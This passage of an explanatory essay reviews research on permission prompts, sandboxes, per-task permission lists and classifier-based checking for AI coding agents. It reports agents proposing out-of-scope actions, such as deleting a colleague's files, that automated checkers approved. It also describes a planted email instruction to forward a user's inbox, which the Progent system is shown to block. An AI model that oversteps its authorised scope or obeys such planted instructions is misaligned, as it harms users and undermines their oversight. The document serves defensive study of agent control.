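Most saved rules begin with somebody reading a prompt, and people were reading such prompts badly long before AI agents existed. Android phones used to show an app's permissions before installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported on an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. The warnings did help a minority, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

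Coding agents ask for permission much more often than apps did. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others.

Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. It did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring, and it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so programmers may do better on real projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an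 automatic alternative to the prompts.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. Reading the code is a poor substitute for reading the commands, because a deleted database or a copied password may leave no trace in the code.

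### Setting a boundary instead of asking

One remedy is for agents to ask permission less often. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and websites an agent's commands can reach, and the agent needs permission only to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight, and the user would stay in the early stretch where Anthropic's testers did best. Even there, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough.

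A sandbox is also a permission list that somebody has to maintain, though it lists places instead of commands. If Devbox needs to download a package from a website outside the boundary, the tests will stop again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. *Permission Denied* (2026) sets out a way to measure this burden by running the same coding tasks under increasingly strict limits and comparing the agents' success and expense.

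The boundary wouldn't have protected the programmer's folder from the broad Devbox rule, because the agent needs to change that folder to do its work. But it would have protected the rest of her computer from the command. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, not the agent's own file tools or its connections to outside services.

### Rules about consequences

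A programmer can understand a rule about `npm test`, but most people who let an agent handle their email and shopping would struggle to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested plain-language rules on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

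One group approved or refused every action, and a second group ruled only on the actions that a model referred to them. Members of the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

Setting rules in advance cut the third group's prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions. The first group stopped 60% and the second 54%, although the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable. The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

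Rules about consequences are easier to keep current because they can cover tools built after the user set them. Yan had a model read each tool's name and description and assign it to categories such as "delete" or "spend". In a simulation with a "never" rule for each category, the model let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts to 7%. The user then has to read those prompts, with the results described above.

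### A new list for each task

Permission lists grow because rules stay on them after the task that required them is finished. An alternative is to write a short list for each task and discard it afterwards. For the date correction, the list would allow the agent only to edit the claims project and run its tests.

Companies have rarely reset employees' access for every job, because no administrator could keep up. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, since their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions from it. The software can still get them wrong. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's choices with people's on 60 tasks. After reviewers resolved the 20 disagreements, ten of which turned out to be the people's mistakes, the model's remaining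 error was withholding needed permissions, at a rate of 4.4%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a benchmark called AuthBench, on which leading models both withheld access that a task required and granted access that it didn't.

A list written at the start also can't include needs that the agent discovers later. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with this by letting the list change during the task. Progent is a system with its own policy language, in which each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive. It blocks any call that matches no rule. Suppose a user tells an agent to do whatever Alice's email asks:

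1. A model writes a first policy that lets the agent do nothing except search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this. Because the new policy would allow more than the old one, the change needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the policy so that the agent can post only to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
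4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction fools the model into proposing a rule for this, the rule would widen the policy, so it needs approval too.

A change widens the policy if the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. A logic program checks for this instead of a language model, so an attacker can't use a planted instruction to disguise a wider permission as a narrower one. In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, only 6% of updates widened the policy.

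On AgentDojo, such planted instructions succeeded in 39.9% of attempts without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent only slightly impaired ordinary work on either benchmark. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening of permissions to imitate a careless user, so most of the benefit came from the model's policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Users who approve 97% of prompts are unlikely to match that reviewer, though they would have far fewer prompts to read.

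People can also write Progent's rules by hand. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) considers this error-prone even with Progent's checking tools, and notes that the automatic updates still depend on a model to filter out malicious text.

### A second model that judges unlisted actions

Claude Code's auto mode keeps the permission list, but a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, replaces the user in reviewing commands that aren't on it. Read-only tools, commands covered by narrow allow rules, and edits inside the project mostly go ahead without this review. The classifier judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

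The review starts with a quick check that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also approved more of the actions that staff had not wanted, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

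In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, doing much better than people. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026. The classifier uses some computing on each action it reviews, but Anthropic no longer charges those subscribers for it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

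Obviously dangerous commands are the easy case, however. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents on tasks where the user's request left the limits unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. In 132 of the 143 cases where an agent went too far, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit the agent broke.

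Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify which owner, environment and piece of software the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
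| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, but using stronger models did not do so consistently. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Yang and colleagues took the statements of the limits from the answer key, so a busy programmer's statements would be less complete and help less.

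Some errors remained because a checker recognised a limit but gave it too little weight. In one run, Codex rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible. Its developer could correct this by adding a rule that lack of authorisation is enough to block an action.

Someone therefore still has to write entries for a model that judges unlisted actions, but the entries can describe limits instead of commands. The insurer's programmer could write, "Work only in my copy of the claims project, and don't delete anything you didn't create." That entry would still have applied after the switch to Devbox because it doesn't mention how the tests start. It would also have given the classifier a basis for blocking the deletion.

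### Taking old entries off the list

Designers have put more work into granting permissions than into withdrawing them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents were generally better, but in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept their access when a user reopened them.

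Auto mode ignores existing allow rules that are broad enough to run any program, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic recognises them using another list, of rules known to be too broad, and concedes that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

A log of the agent's actions allows a more thorough clean-up, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or checked one. Suppose the programmer's log shows that in a month the agent used Devbox 190 times to run tests, 21 times to format code and once to install a package. She can replace `devbox run *` with two exact rules, one for the tests and one for the formatting, so that she is prompted only when the agent tries to do something else, such as install a package.

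A programmer could also delete any rule that nobody has used for 30 days. If her agent needs the rule again, she only has to answer one prompt. Automatic expiry suits the digital-lock exemptions badly, because a repair technician who loses one may wait years to get it back. Nobody can answer prompts while an agent works unattended, so the programmer should run through such a task once before leaving it overnight.

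Anthropic also lets a team keep its shared rules in version control, the system that records changes to the project's code. Whoever moves the project to Devbox could then add `devbox run npm test` to the list in the same change, and a colleague could review both together. The new rule would take effect together with the new command, so nobody would have to write a broad rule the next morning.
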